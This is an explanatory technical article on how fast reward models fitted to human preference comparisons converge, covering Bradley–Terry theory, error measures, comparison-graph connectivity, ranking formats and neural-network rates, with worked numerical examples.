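# How fast reward models learn from preferences, and what happens when the true reward lies outside the model class

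## How is a reward model learned from comparisons, and how is its error measured?

A reward model is a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward, as a measure of how good the response is. Developers of language models fit reward models to human judgements and then use them in place of people, either to train a language model on far more responses than anyone could read or to pick the best of several drafts. Reward models became common through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual form of RLHF, in which a developer trains a language model to imitate good answers, fits a reward model to human preferences, and then adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher rewards. Errors in the reward model affect every later step, so their size matters,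 as does how quickly more data removes them.

### From one comparison to a reward

The judgements are usually comparisons, because most people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. Each record contains a prompt, the response the labeller preferred and the response they rejected. In an example that Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models, the prompt is a question about who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", and another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The labeller preferred the second answer. The record does not show how strong that preference was or whether another labeller would have agreed.

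Turning such records into numbers takes an assumption about how rewards produce choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount. Write r*(x, y) for the true reward of response y to prompt x. The model is then

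P(a labeller prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r*(x, y₁) − r*(x, y₂)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Here σ is the logistic function, so when two responses have equal rewards, the labeller is equally likely to prefer either one. When the rewards differ by 1, the labeller prefers the response with the higher reward with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. This probability rises to 88% for a difference of 2 and to more than 99% for a difference of 5.

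*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that leads to this formula. Every response has a fixed true value, each labeller adds a personal bias to it and picks the response with the larger total, and the difference between two biases follows a logistic distribution. How often labellers disagree therefore shows how far apart two responses are in value. If labellers always agreed, the data would show only the order of the responses.

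A reward model is fitted by minimising the log loss, which for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that a candidate reward function assigns to the labeller's choice. If the function scores the preferred response 1 unit higher than the other, the loss is 0.31. Had the labeller chosen the other response, the loss would have been 1.31. The maximum likelihood fit, written r̂, is the function with the lowest average loss over all n comparisons, which is also the one that makes the observed choices most probable. If 100 labellers see one pair and 73 choose the first response, the average loss is lowest when the function scores that response almost exactly 1 unit higher than the second.

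### Why only differences can be learned

Suppose two answers to a prompt have rewards 3 and 2. Adding 100 to both leaves the gap at 1 and the probability that the first is preferred at 73%. The same holds for any constant c and any pair of responses, since (r₁ + c) − (r₂ + c) = r₁ − r₂, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. The predicted probabilities don't change, so neither does the log loss, and no number of comparisons within prompts can reveal the constant, which statisticians call non-identifiable. The usual remedy is to fix the constant by convention. For example, *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) requires the rewards of all responses to a prompt to sum to zero.

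The constant does not affect comparisons between answers to the same prompt, but it matters when a developer pools responses to many prompts and keeps those with the highest scores. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) kept the top 30% of such a pool, first using the original scores and then after subtracting from each score the reward model's average on other responses to the same prompt. The subtraction preserved every ranking within a prompt but lowered the average helpfulness of the selected responses for all six of the main reward models they tested, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Three of the six were trained on pairwise preferences, so their scores held usable information about differences between prompts even though the Bradley–Terry loss does not require it. That information presumably came from the way the networks generalise.

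Multiplying the rewards changes the preference probabilities. Doubling them, for example, turns a 73% preference into an 88% one, so we can distinguish the two scales from the data. However, the scale depends on how noisy we assume labellers are. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) divides the reward gap by an explicit noise scale, and only the ratio of the two affects the labels.

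### The reward class and the two parts of error

The developer fits a reward model by choosing a function from a restricted set, called the reward class, whose members score similar responses in related ways. The restriction is needed because a given response typically appears in only one comparison, and the developer also needs scores for responses that no labeller has seen. Fitting a separate score for each item works for Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, where Sun and colleagues count 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 for each model.

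The simplest reward class is linear. A pretrained language model turns each prompt and response into a list of d numbers, the features φ(x, y), and the reward is a weighted sum of them, θ·φ(x, y). Training fits only the weights θ. Liu and colleagues give d as 4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Developers often train the whole network along with θ, which makes the class much larger.

A reward class is correctly specified if some member of it reproduces the true preference probabilities exactly under the Bradley–Terry model, and misspecified if none does. Misspecification can arise because the class is too limited. For example, a reward that is linear in length cannot express a preference for medium-length answers. It can also arise because no reward function can reproduce the preferences. If most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the rewards would have to satisfy r(A) >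 r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. Fang and colleagues explain this limitation by noting that ten responses have 45 pairwise probabilities, while the Bradley–Terry model has only nine free parameters to match them. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that a misspecified fit still converges as data accumulate. It converges to the KL projection, the member of the class whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones in KL divergence.

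Total error accordingly has two parts. Let L(r) be the average log loss of a reward function r on fresh comparisons, and Lₙ(r) its average loss on the n comparisons in hand. Luo and colleagues prove a bound that amounts to

L(r̂) − L(r*) ≤ 2 · (largest gap between L and Lₙ in the class) + (smallest value of L(r) − L(r*) in the class).

The first term is the estimation error, which arises because a finite sample of comparisons is never quite representative, and it shrinks as n grows. The second is the approximation error, the shortfall of the best function in the class, which does not depend on n. With the reward that is linear in length, a million more comparisons would determine the slope very precisely, but the model still could not represent the preference for medium-length answers. A larger class reduces the approximation error but usually raises the estimation error, because it contains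 more functions that happen to fit the noise.

### Two uses of a reward model

How much an error matters depends on how the developer uses r̂. In policy training, the developer uses reinforcement learning to adjust a language model, called the policy, so that its responses score higher under r̂. Developers usually keep the policy close to the reference policy it started from by penalizing or capping the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

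In best-of-N, the developer draws N responses from the reference policy and returns the one that r̂ scores highest. This requires no further training of the language model, but each answer requires generating N responses, and a larger N makes it more likely that errors in r̂ determine which response is returned.

### Four measures of error

**Parameter error** is the distance between the fitted weights θ̂ and the true weights θ*. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, measure it as the root mean square difference, over the compared pairs, between the reward gap that θ̂ predicts and the true gap. This measure depends on the data, so an error in a feature's weight does not increase it if no compared pair differs in that feature. Parameter error is the natural quantity in proofs about linear classes, but it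 means little for neural networks because very different weights can compute the same function.

**Squared reward error** is the average of (r̂ − r*)² over responses from the reference policy, after fixing the constant for each prompt. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) use it to derive guarantees for best-of-N in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*. They call it arguably the most common measure in this literature, though they grant that it may not be the tightest. A value of 0.25 means misjudging a typical response by half a unit.

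**Pairwise ordering error** is how often r̂ and r* order two responses from the reference policy differently. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) counts opposite orderings as 1 and a tie under only one of the two functions as one half. Reward model benchmarks mostly report accuracy, which is one minus this error. Pairwise ordering error suits best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores.

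A model can have no ordering error and a very large squared error. Suppose three equally likely responses have true rewards of −1, 0 and 1, and a reward model scores them −10, 0 and 10. Every pair is in the right order, but the squared errors are 81, 0 and 81, which average 54. Sriraman and Block prove more generally that multiplying the true reward by a large enough constant makes the squared error arbitrarily large. Best-of-N would return the same responses with either set of scores. Policy training would behave differently, because multiplying the rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing the KL penalty by ten. Shrinking the rewards also causes problems. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can make policy training arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly equal rewards to the responses the policy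 is likely to produce.

A learned reward can also have a small squared error and still rank every pair in the wrong order. Suppose three options have true rewards of 0, 0.01 and 0.02, and learned rewards of 0.02, 0.01 and 0. Every pair is reversed, but the mean squared error is below 0.0003. These mistakes matter little, because even the worst choice loses only 0.02 in true reward.

**Regret** is how far a policy falls short of a comparison policy in true reward, and it is what the developer ultimately cares about. Zhu and colleagues compare against the best possible policy. Sriraman and Block prefer to measure the shortfall in win rate, the share of cases in which a policy's response beats one from the reference policy. They prefer this because, when people supply only comparisons, it is unclear whether the numerical size of r* means anything.

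Regret also takes the most work to measure of the four, because someone has to train or run the policy and then judge its responses. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested whether accuracy could stand in for regret. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels and treated each in turn as the true reward. The rank correlation between accuracy and the policy's performance under the "true" model was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different regret.

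One reason is that the other measures average over typical responses, while optimisation moves the policy towards untypical ones. Suppose the reference policy produces some bad response once in 10,000 draws, and r̂ scores it 2 units above a typical answer when its true reward is 8 units below. The mistake adds only 0.01 to the mean squared error and almost nothing to the ordering error. But a policy that learns to give this response every time is 8 units worse than the reference policy. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, prove that a low enough expected error guarantees low regret, but that at any fixed level of error, regret can still be large under some realistic data distributions.

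### What a rate means

Most theorems about reward models give a rate, which is how fast a bound on the error falls as n grows, ignoring constant factors. In practice, the rate determines how much more data is needed to reduce that bound by a given factor.

| Rate | Comparisons needed to halve the error | Comparisons needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1/n | 2 times as many | 10 times as many |
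| 1/√n | 4 times as many | 100 times as many |
| 1/n^(1/3) | 8 times as many | 1,000 times as many |

The largest dataset in Aouad and colleagues has 300,000 comparisons. If the error falls as 1/√n, halving it would take 1.2 million comparisons in total, and reducing it to a tenth would take 30 million.

A convergence rate can only be interpreted alongside the error it describes. A squared error that falls as 1/n is the same result as a root mean square error that falls as 1/√n. Regret can fall more slowly than the reward error behind it. Without further assumptions, Luo and colleagues bound regret by a constant times the cube root of a squared reward error, so a squared error that falls as 1/n guarantees only regret of order 1/n^(1/3). Constants matter too, because the number of comparisons needed under the Bradley–Terry model can grow exponentially with the largest reward, as Sriraman and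 Block point out. At a reward gap of 10, labellers choose the worse response about once in 22,000 comparisons, so it is very hard to tell a gap of 10 from a gap of 12 with a dataset of ordinary size.

Rates of this kind describe only the estimation error. Suppose the total error after n comparisons is 0.10 + 10/√n, where 0.10 is the approximation error. The total is 0.20 at 10,000 comparisons, 0.15 at 40,000, and 0.11 at a million, and more data cannot bring it below 0.10.

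## How fast does it converge when the true reward lies in the class?

Statisticians have largely settled the rate for two reward classes. One gives every item its own score, as in a ranking of chess players or language models. The other is the linear class, θ·φ(x, y), with d known features. The first is a special case of the second, with one feature per item that equals 1 for that item and 0 for the rest, so the same bound covers both. If the true reward lies in the class, the squared error of the maximum likelihood fit is of order d/n. The error can still be far larger than d/n, because it also depends on the range of the rewards and on which responses the labellers compare.

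### A single pair of responses

Suppose labellers compare the same two responses n times and the true reward gap is Δ. They prefer the better response with probability p = σ(Δ), and the maximum likelihood fit is the gap at which the predicted share of wins equals the observed share. For large n, the standard error of the fitted gap is

1/√(n · p(1 − p)).

At n = 1,000, the standard error of the estimated reward gap is 0.07 when the true gap is 1 and 0.39 when the true gap is 5. Measuring the larger gap as precisely as the smaller one would take about 30 times as many comparisons, because p(1 − p) is 0.197 at a gap of 1 and 0.0066 at a gap of 5.

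The size of a reward gap is estimated from upsets, the cases where a labeller prefers the worse response. A gap of 1 produces about 269 upsets in 1,000 comparisons, and a gap of 5 produces about 7. With so few upsets, chance has a large effect on the estimate. If there are 5, the fitted gap is 5.3, and if there are 9, it is 4.7. At a gap of 10, there is a 96% chance of no upsets in 1,000 comparisons, and the fitted gap is then infinite unless the developer caps it.

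### The bound for d features

Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖²_D ≤ C · (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n).

Here xᵢ is the difference between the features of the two responses in comparison i. The left side is the squared parameter error, measured as the average squared gap error ((θ̂ − θ*)·xᵢ)² over the n comparisons. C is an unspecified constant, and γ is the smallest value of p(1 − p) that the allowed rewards can produce. If the features have length at most L and the weights have length at most B, every reward lies between −LB and LB, so gaps can reach 2LB and γ = 1/(2 + e^(2LB) + e^(−2LB)). The bound needs an extra term unless the compared pairs differ in every direction of θ.

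The published lemma has LB in the formula for γ, but its proof gives 2LB. For rewards between −2.5 and 2.5, this correction raises 1/γ² from about 200 to about 22,600.

The proof shows that the gradient of the loss is small at the true weights and that the loss curves upwards, so the minimiser cannot be far from those weights. It is easiest to follow if we first rescale the features so that the differences xᵢ have an average square of 1 in every direction. The norm above then becomes ordinary length, and the average squared length of xᵢ is d.

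Take the gradient first. At θ*, the gradient g of the average log loss is, up to sign, the average of (labelᵢ − pᵢ)xᵢ, where the label is 1 if the labeller prefers the first response and pᵢ is the true probability of that choice. Each term has mean zero because the labels really do follow the probabilities pᵢ, and this is where the proof uses correct specification. Since the labels are independent, the cross terms cancel on average, and the mean of |g|² is

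(1/n²) · Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)|xᵢ|² ≤ d/(4n).

The log loss at a predicted gap t has second derivative σ(t)(1 − σ(t)), which is at least γ. Moving away from θ* by a vector v therefore increases the average loss by at least (γ/2)|v|² − |g||v|.

The fit θ̂ minimises the loss, so its loss is no higher than that of θ*. With v = θ̂ − θ*, this means (γ/2)|v|² ≤ |g||v|, or |v| ≤ 2|g|/γ. Squaring and averaging gives an expected squared error of at most (4/γ²) · d/(4n) = d/(γ²n). Zhu and colleagues use a concentration inequality for |g|² instead of its mean, which introduces the log(1/δ) term.

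The bound has the right dependence on d and n, but its dependence on the reward range is very pessimistic. For a single pair, the squared standard error is 1/(n · p(1 − p)), while the bound has a second factor of p(1 − p) in the denominator. That factor appears because the proof combines the noisiest possible labels with the flattest possible loss, even though the label variance and the loss curvature both equal p(1 − p) for any one comparison. At a gap of 5 and n = 1,000, the squared standard error is 0.15 and the bound is 22.6.

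The difference is large at realistic sizes too. With 4,096 features and 300,000 comparisons, d/n is about 0.014. If p(1 − p) is about 0.2 for most pairs, large-sample theory gives a mean squared gap error of 0.07, so the predicted gap is typically off by about 0.26. If gaps can reach 2, the bound d/(γ²n) guarantees only that the mean squared error is at most 1.24.

### Why no method can beat d/n

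No fitting procedure can improve on this rate. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) prove that, for per-item scores, every method has a worst-case squared error of at least a constant times d/n once n is large enough. The proof uses a set of candidate score vectors whose number grows exponentially with d, spaced so that any two are about d/n apart in squared distance. The KL divergence between the data distributions for two candidates is about n times this distance, or about d. Identifying the true vector also takes information of order d, the logarithm of the number of candidates. If the spacing is slightly smaller, the data can't reliably identify the true vector, so any method must sometimes be wrong by about the spacing. Zhu and colleagues note that a similar argument shows their linear bound is optimal.

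The upper and lower bounds match in d and n, but not in the reward range. Ignoring unspecified constants, the range factors in Shah and colleagues' bounds differ by a factor of about 50 when the largest reward gap is 2, and about 200,000 when it is 5. Shah and colleagues prove that some dependence on the range is unavoidable, since the worst-case error grows without limit if rewards can be arbitrarily large.

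Asking people for numeric ratings would not improve the rate either, even though a rating seems to carry much more information than a choice between two options. Shah and colleagues show that with noisy ratings the error depends on d and n in the same way, so which method is better depends on how noisy each kind of judgement is.

### How the comparisons connect the items

All of these errors are averages over the pairs that labellers compared. A developer also needs to know the difference in score between items that nobody compared directly, and estimating it depends on how chains of comparisons connect those items. We can draw a graph in which each item is a point and a line joins any two items that labellers compare. If this graph has two disconnected pieces, we can't learn how the scores in one relate to those in the other, however many comparisons we collect within each piece.

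For connected graphs, Shah and colleagues bound the total squared error over all d items by a range factor times d/(λ₂n). Here λ₂ is the spectral gap, the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph Laplacian, a matrix whose entries record what fraction of the comparisons each pair receives. It equals the smallest average squared gap error on the compared pairs, taken over all patterns of score errors that sum to zero and whose squares sum to 1. A small λ₂ means that some large error in the scores barely affects the gaps between compared pairs. For example, if labellers compare only neighbours in a long chain, the fitted scores can drift steadily from one end to the other while every neighbouring gap is almost right.

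No graph has λ₂ above 2/(d − 1), so the best possible total error is of order d²/n, or d/n per item. The table compares four graphs, each with a million comparisons of 100 equally good items, spread evenly over the pairs in the graph.

| Comparison graph | Pairs compared | Standard error of the gap between the two most remote items | Order of the worst-case total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
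| Complete: every pair | 4,950 | 0.020 | d²/n |
| Star: one item against each of the others | 99 | 0.028 | d²/n |
| Barbell: every pair within two groups of 50, plus one pair across | 2,451 | 0.103 | between d³/n and d⁴/n |
| Chain: neighbours only | 99 | 0.198 | between d³/n and d⁴/n |

The star and the chain use the same number of pairs, yet the chain's standard error is seven times as large. The barbell compares 25 times as many pairs as the star and still does worse, because only one pair links its two groups. In simulations by Shah and colleagues with a closely related choice model, the error on complete graphs and stars scaled as d²/n, with a constant of at most 9.

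The standard errors in the table come from an analogy with electrical circuits. Each pair of items acts as a resistor whose resistance is the squared standard error from the single-pair example, 1/(m · p(1 − p)), where m is the number of times labellers compare that pair. For large samples, the squared standard error of the gap between any two items is the effective resistance between them. Resistances add along a chain, and parallel routes lower the effective resistance.

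Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, turn this analogy into a guarantee for graphs of any shape. With high probability, the error in the gap between items i and j is, for every pair at once, at most of order

√(Rᵢⱼ · log d) + (log d)²/Λ₂,

times factors that grow exponentially with the reward range. Rᵢⱼ is the effective resistance, and Λ₂ is the spectral gap computed from the number of comparisons instead of their fractions, so it grows with the data. Earlier results mostly assumed that every pair was equally likely to be compared, or that no item appeared much more often than the others. As Fang and colleagues note, real comparison networks tend to be clustered and uneven. Han and colleagues need only a minimum: if every pair has at least some probability q of being compared, all the gaps converge provided d·q grows faster than (log d)². With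 10,000 items, (log d)² is about 85, so, constants aside, each item needs somewhat more than 85 opponents rather than 9,999.

The second term in Han and colleagues' bound can be larger than the first. Suppose labellers compare each of two items L times with every one of the other d − 2 items. Each new item adds another route between the two, so the resistance between them falls towards zero as d grows. The second term, of order (log d)²/L, does not fall, and Han and colleagues show that their bound is tight up to logarithmic factors for graphs of this kind. Each new item also adds an unknown score, estimated from only 2L comparisons, and the resulting bias does not average out. Separate scores for each item would be impossible to learn from language-model data, which have even fewer comparisons per item, but a linear reward can converge there because all responses share the same weights.

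The spectral gap can also overstate how much a poor graph increases the error. For 100 items, λ₂ is about 2,000 times smaller for the chain than for the complete graph, but the large-sample total squared error is only 34 times larger, because λ₂ describes only the worst pattern of errors, while label noise spreads over all patterns. Shah and colleagues conjectured that the true error scales with the sum of the inverse eigenvalues, which would make the chain's error scale as d³/n.

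Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, reach a similar conclusion for linear rewards and any fixed set of comparisons. Their lower bound on the error depends on the trace of the inverse Fisher information matrix. The trace sums over all directions, and the Fisher information matrix weights each comparison in proportion to p(1 − p). With enough data, the error of the maximum likelihood fit matches the bound up to constants and logarithmic factors. Li and Xu also don't assume that the developer caps the weights in advance. Without a cap the fit can be infinite, as with the pair that had no upsets, but they give a sample size above which a finite fit exists with high probability. Below that size, a cap or a penalty on large weights still gives a finite fit, but the developer's choice of either largely determines the size of the fitted gap.

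### From compared pairs to new responses

The spectral gap applies only to per-item scores. Pukdee and colleagues generalise it to any reward class with a quantity they call the connectivity degree. For two reward functions f and g in the class, take

(average squared difference between their gaps on compared pairs) / (variance of f − g over the responses on which the model will be judged),

where the variance is within each prompt. The connectivity degree, λ_conn, is the smallest value of this ratio over all f and g. It is small when two functions agree on nearly everything the labellers compared but disagree on the responses that matter later. Once we know the mean squared gap error on the compared pairs, multiplying it by 2/λ_conn bounds the error on pairs of new responses.

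With per-item scores and a uniform test distribution, λ_conn is d times the spectral gap. In the linear class, it is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that measures how much the features vary between compared responses relative to how much they vary in the test distribution. If labellers compare independent draws from the test distribution, the ratio is 2 for every f and g, and the error on new pairs equals the error on compared ones. Suppose one feature is factual accuracy, independent of the others, and its differences in compared pairs have a hundredth of the variance they have in new pairs. Then λ_conn is at most 0.02, and a given guarantee needs at least 100 times as many comparisons. Poor connectivity also affects policies. Zhu and colleagues construct a four-response problem in which always choosing the response with the highest fitted reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1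 for every n.

Pukdee and colleagues' own bound holds for any bounded class, but this generality makes the rate slower. For a linear class, their bound on the squared error falls only as 1/√n, while the argument based on curvature gives d/n. The rate is slower because they control the sampling error of the loss over the entire class instead of only near the true reward. Their theorem is therefore more useful for showing how the choice of comparisons matters than for calculating how many to collect.

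### Getting the order right

A large reward gap is harder to estimate precisely than a small one, but its sign is easier to get right. After 1,000 comparisons of one pair, the estimate of a true gap of 5 has a standard error of 0.39 and a negligible chance of having the wrong sign. For a true gap of 0.1, the standard error is only 0.06, but the estimate has the wrong sign about 6% of the time.

Pukdee and colleagues combine this effect with connectivity in a bound on the pairwise ordering error. A pair can be in the wrong order only if the error in its gap is at least as large as the true gap, which they call the margin. Pick any threshold k. Every wrongly ordered pair has either a margin below k or a gap error of at least k. If the mean squared gap error is E, then by Markov's inequality at most a fraction E/k² of pairs can have errors that large. Hence

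ordering error ≤ (share of pairs with margin below k) + E/k²,

and connectivity enters through E. If every margin is at least 1 and E is 0.01, the ordering error is at most 1%. If the margins are instead spread evenly between 0 and 5, the best choice of k is about 0.46 and the bound is 14%. It is a loose bound, since normally distributed errors of the same size would put only 0.8% of pairs in the wrong order. It also understates the rate: when E falls as 1/n, the bound falls as 1/n^(1/3), while the ordering error under normal errors falls as 1/√n.

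They tested both factors by fitting a small neural network to synthetic comparisons among 16 items with known scores. When they replaced the true scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, which widened the smallest margins, the network ordered more pairs correctly. The improvement was greatest with few comparisons and on the closest pairs. They also varied how often the rejected response had a high score. Connectivity was highest when they drew rejected responses almost uniformly and fell more than 600-fold when they drew mostly high-scoring ones. Accuracy was low when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy. Choosing comparisons to raise connectivity helped only when the margins were already large. These experiments are tiny, but their results fit the theory, and Pukdee and colleagues report that connectivity also helps explain accuracy on real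 preference data.

### Rankings of more than two responses

Developers can also ask labellers to rank K responses at once. This is usually described by the Plackett–Luce model, in which the labeller chooses each response as the best with probability proportional to e^reward, then chooses among the rest in the same way until all are ranked. With K = 2, this is the Bradley–Terry model. Plackett–Luce assumes that adding a third response never changes the relative odds of choosing between the first two. Fang and colleagues note that critics often call this assumption too restrictive.

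There are two common ways to fit a reward model to rankings. One maximises the probability of the full ranking. The other, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF, splits each ranking into its K(K − 1)/2 pairs and treats them as separate comparisons. Zhu and colleagues prove that both converge at the rate d/n, where n now counts rankings. Their bound for the full-ranking fit contains an extra factor of K⁴, which they attribute to a loose proof. For large n, the full-ranking fit has the smaller variance. It also had the smaller error in their simulations with up to 500 rankings, by a wider margin at K = 9 than at K = 4.

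When the K rewards are nearly equal, we can calculate from the model how many independent comparisons a ranking is equivalent to, where each comparison is between two of the K responses picked at random.

| Responses shown | Pairs in the ranking | Worth of the full ranking, fitted whole | Worth when split into pairs | Worth if the labeller only picks the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
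| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 | 1.8 |

Splitting the rankings into pairs therefore loses little information, about 6% at K = 4 and 12% at K = 9. Counting the pairs as independent data is a more serious mistake. Splitting 1,000 rankings of nine responses gives 36,000 pairs, but these carry only as much information as about 11,000 independent comparisons, so standard errors that assume 36,000 would be too small by a factor of 1.8.

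In this setting, asking only for the best of K responses is always worth less than two comparisons, however large K is. Shah and colleagues find more generally that, for a fixed number of options, this format changes the constants in the error but not its dependence on d and n. They also cite advice from psychology that people should be shown no more than seven options at a time, which limits how far developers can raise K before the labels get worse.

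## What rates hold for neural networks, and when is learning faster?

The rate d/n applies when the features are known and fixed. Training the whole network changes the features, so the rate has to be derived from another measure of how rich the reward class is. Most of the resulting rates are slower.

### How well a class can fit noise

The standard measure is Rademacher complexity. Toss a coin for each of the n comparisons, then look for the reward function in the class whose losses best match the tosses, high on heads and low on tails. In symbols,

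Rₙ = E[ max over r in the class of (1/n) · Σ εᵢ ℓᵢ(r) ],

where ℓᵢ(r) is the log loss of r on comparison i and εᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A class with only one function has Rₙ = 0, because the signs cancel on average. A class that can produce any pattern of losses between 0 and M has Rₙ = M/2, however large n is. It can match any coin tosses, so a low loss on the data is no evidence that the fit will do well on new comparisons.

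With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest gap between L and Lₙ in the class is at most

2Rₙ + M√(log(2/δ)/(2n)),

where M is now the largest possible loss. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves a bound of this kind for reward models. Replacing one comparison changes the average loss by at most M/n, so the largest gap stays close to its mean. To bound the mean, imagine a second dataset of the same size and use its average loss in place of L. Swapping a comparison between the two datasets leaves the distribution of the result unchanged, so we can decide each swap by a coin toss, which is where the random signs come from.

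For many classes, Rₙ and the whole bound fall as 1/√n, but the bound can still be very loose. In a linear class whose reward gaps have a root mean square of at most 1, Rₙ is at most √(d/n). With 4,096 features and 300,000 comparisons, that is 0.117, and the first term of the bound alone allows the fit's log loss to exceed that of r* by 0.47. A function that gives every response the same score has an excess loss of only 0.11 when every true gap is 1. By large-sample theory, the fit's actual excess loss is d/(2n), or 0.007. The general bound is larger because it covers the worst function in the class, while the fit ends up near r*.

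The squared gap error is at most 2/γ times the excess log loss. For classes whose Rₙ falls as 1/√n, the squared error therefore also falls as 1/√n, and the root mean square error falls as n^(−1/4). The bound of Pukdee and colleagues uses the same argument, so its rate also depends on the Rademacher complexity of the class.

For neural networks, Rₙ depends on the architecture. Luo and colleagues bound the sampling error by a term of order √(depth × number of weights / n), up to logarithms. With 7 billion weights and 300,000 comparisons, this term is 153 even without the depth factor, which is too large to be useful as a bound on a log loss. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proves a related result, with the usual trade-off between approximation and estimation error, for a method that fits the policy to comparisons without a separate reward model.

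### Smoothness and the curse of dimension

A better rate requires an assumption about the true reward, usually that it is smooth. Roughly speaking, a reward of smoothness s has s bounded derivatives, so similar inputs have similar rewards.

Suppose the inputs fill a d-dimensional cube, which we divide into cells of width h. Within a cell, a polynomial can match the reward to within about h^s, so the squared approximation error is about h^(2s). There are h^(−d) cells, each with a few coefficients to fit, so the squared estimation error is about h^(−d)/n, just as it was d/n for d weights. Narrower cells reduce the first error and increase the second. The two are equal when h = n^(−1/(2s+d)), and the squared error is then of order

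n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

No method has a better worst-case rate over all rewards with this smoothness. The table shows what it means for s = 2.

| Input dimension d | Squared error falls as | Reduction from ten times the data | Data needed to halve the squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | n^(−0.5) | 68% | 4 times as much |
| 10 | n^(−0.29) | 48% | 11 times as much |
| 100 | n^(−0.038) | 8% | 67 million times as much |
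| 4,096 | n^(−0.001) | 0.2% | more than 10³⁰⁰ times as much |

This is the curse of dimension. Halving the width of the cells multiplies their number by 16 in 4 dimensions and by 2¹⁰⁰ in 100 dimensions, and each cell needs its own data. More smoothness improves the rate, which is again 1/√n when s = 50 and d = 100.

### What the deep-network theorems prove

Luo and colleagues treat the prompt as a point in a d-dimensional cube and assume a fixed, finite set of responses, whose rewards are bounded functions of the prompt with smoothness s. They also assume that labellers compare the responses often enough to keep the spectral gap of the comparison graph above a positive constant. The squared reward error of the maximum likelihood fit is then at most of order n^(−s/(2s+d)), up to logarithmic factors. This exponent is half the textbook one. For s = 2, it is 1/4 in 4 dimensions, and in 100 dimensions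 ten times as much data reduces the bound by only 4%.

The halving probably comes from Luo and colleagues' proof, which controls the sampling error over the whole class, as in the Rademacher bound, and doesn't use the curvature of the loss to get a faster rate near r*. Their network is also much larger than anything a developer would train. For s = 2, d = 100 and 10,000 comparisons, their formulas give roughly 160,000 layers, each about a billion units wide. The bound also contains a factor of d³, which is a million here.

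Their experiments show the trade-off between the two parts of error at a much smaller scale. They trained networks with between 64 and about 20 million parameters on 16,384 synthetic comparisons with d = 10. Regret fell as the networks grew and then rose again, but a wide range of sizes gave regret close to the minimum. The experiments do not test the exponent because the number of training comparisons was fixed.

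Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) use a setting closer to language models in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, the conference version of their 2024 paper. A known embedding maps each prompt-response pair to a point in a d-dimensional cube, and the reward is an unknown smooth function of that point. The theorem therefore covers responses that no labeller has seen, and it allows comparisons between answers to different prompts.

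They also assume that labellers seldom see pairs with a near-certain outcome. Specifically, the share of pairs in which one response has a probability below t of winning is at most a constant times t^τ, for some τ between 0 and 1. Up to logarithms, the error in the predicted preference probabilities, measured by a truncated KL divergence, then falls as

n^(−(1+τ)s/((1+τ)s+d)).

With τ = 1 this is the standard rate. For s = 2 in 4 dimensions, lowering τ from 1 to 0 reduces the exponent from 1/2 to 1/3. Converting a probability error into a reward-gap error means dividing by about p(1 − p), which again magnifies the error for near-certain pairs.

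The theorem applies to sparse networks, in which most weights are zero, and assumes training comes close to the lowest possible loss. When τ = 1, the number of nonzero weights must grow as n^(d/(2s+d)), up to logarithms. In 100 dimensions that is n^0.96, or almost one weight per comparison. Real reward models are dense and usually have far more weights than comparisons, so neither theorem describes them directly.

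### Why the dimension may matter less in practice

The rates in the table are for inputs that fill the whole cube. If the inputs lie near a curved surface of much lower dimension, the surface's dimension replaces d, because only the cells near the surface matter. For example, if the embeddings have 4,096 coordinates but real responses vary in only 10 independent ways, then with s = 2, ten times the data could reduce the squared error by 48% instead of 0.2%. The guarantee would cover only responses near the surface, and policy training may produce responses outside that region.

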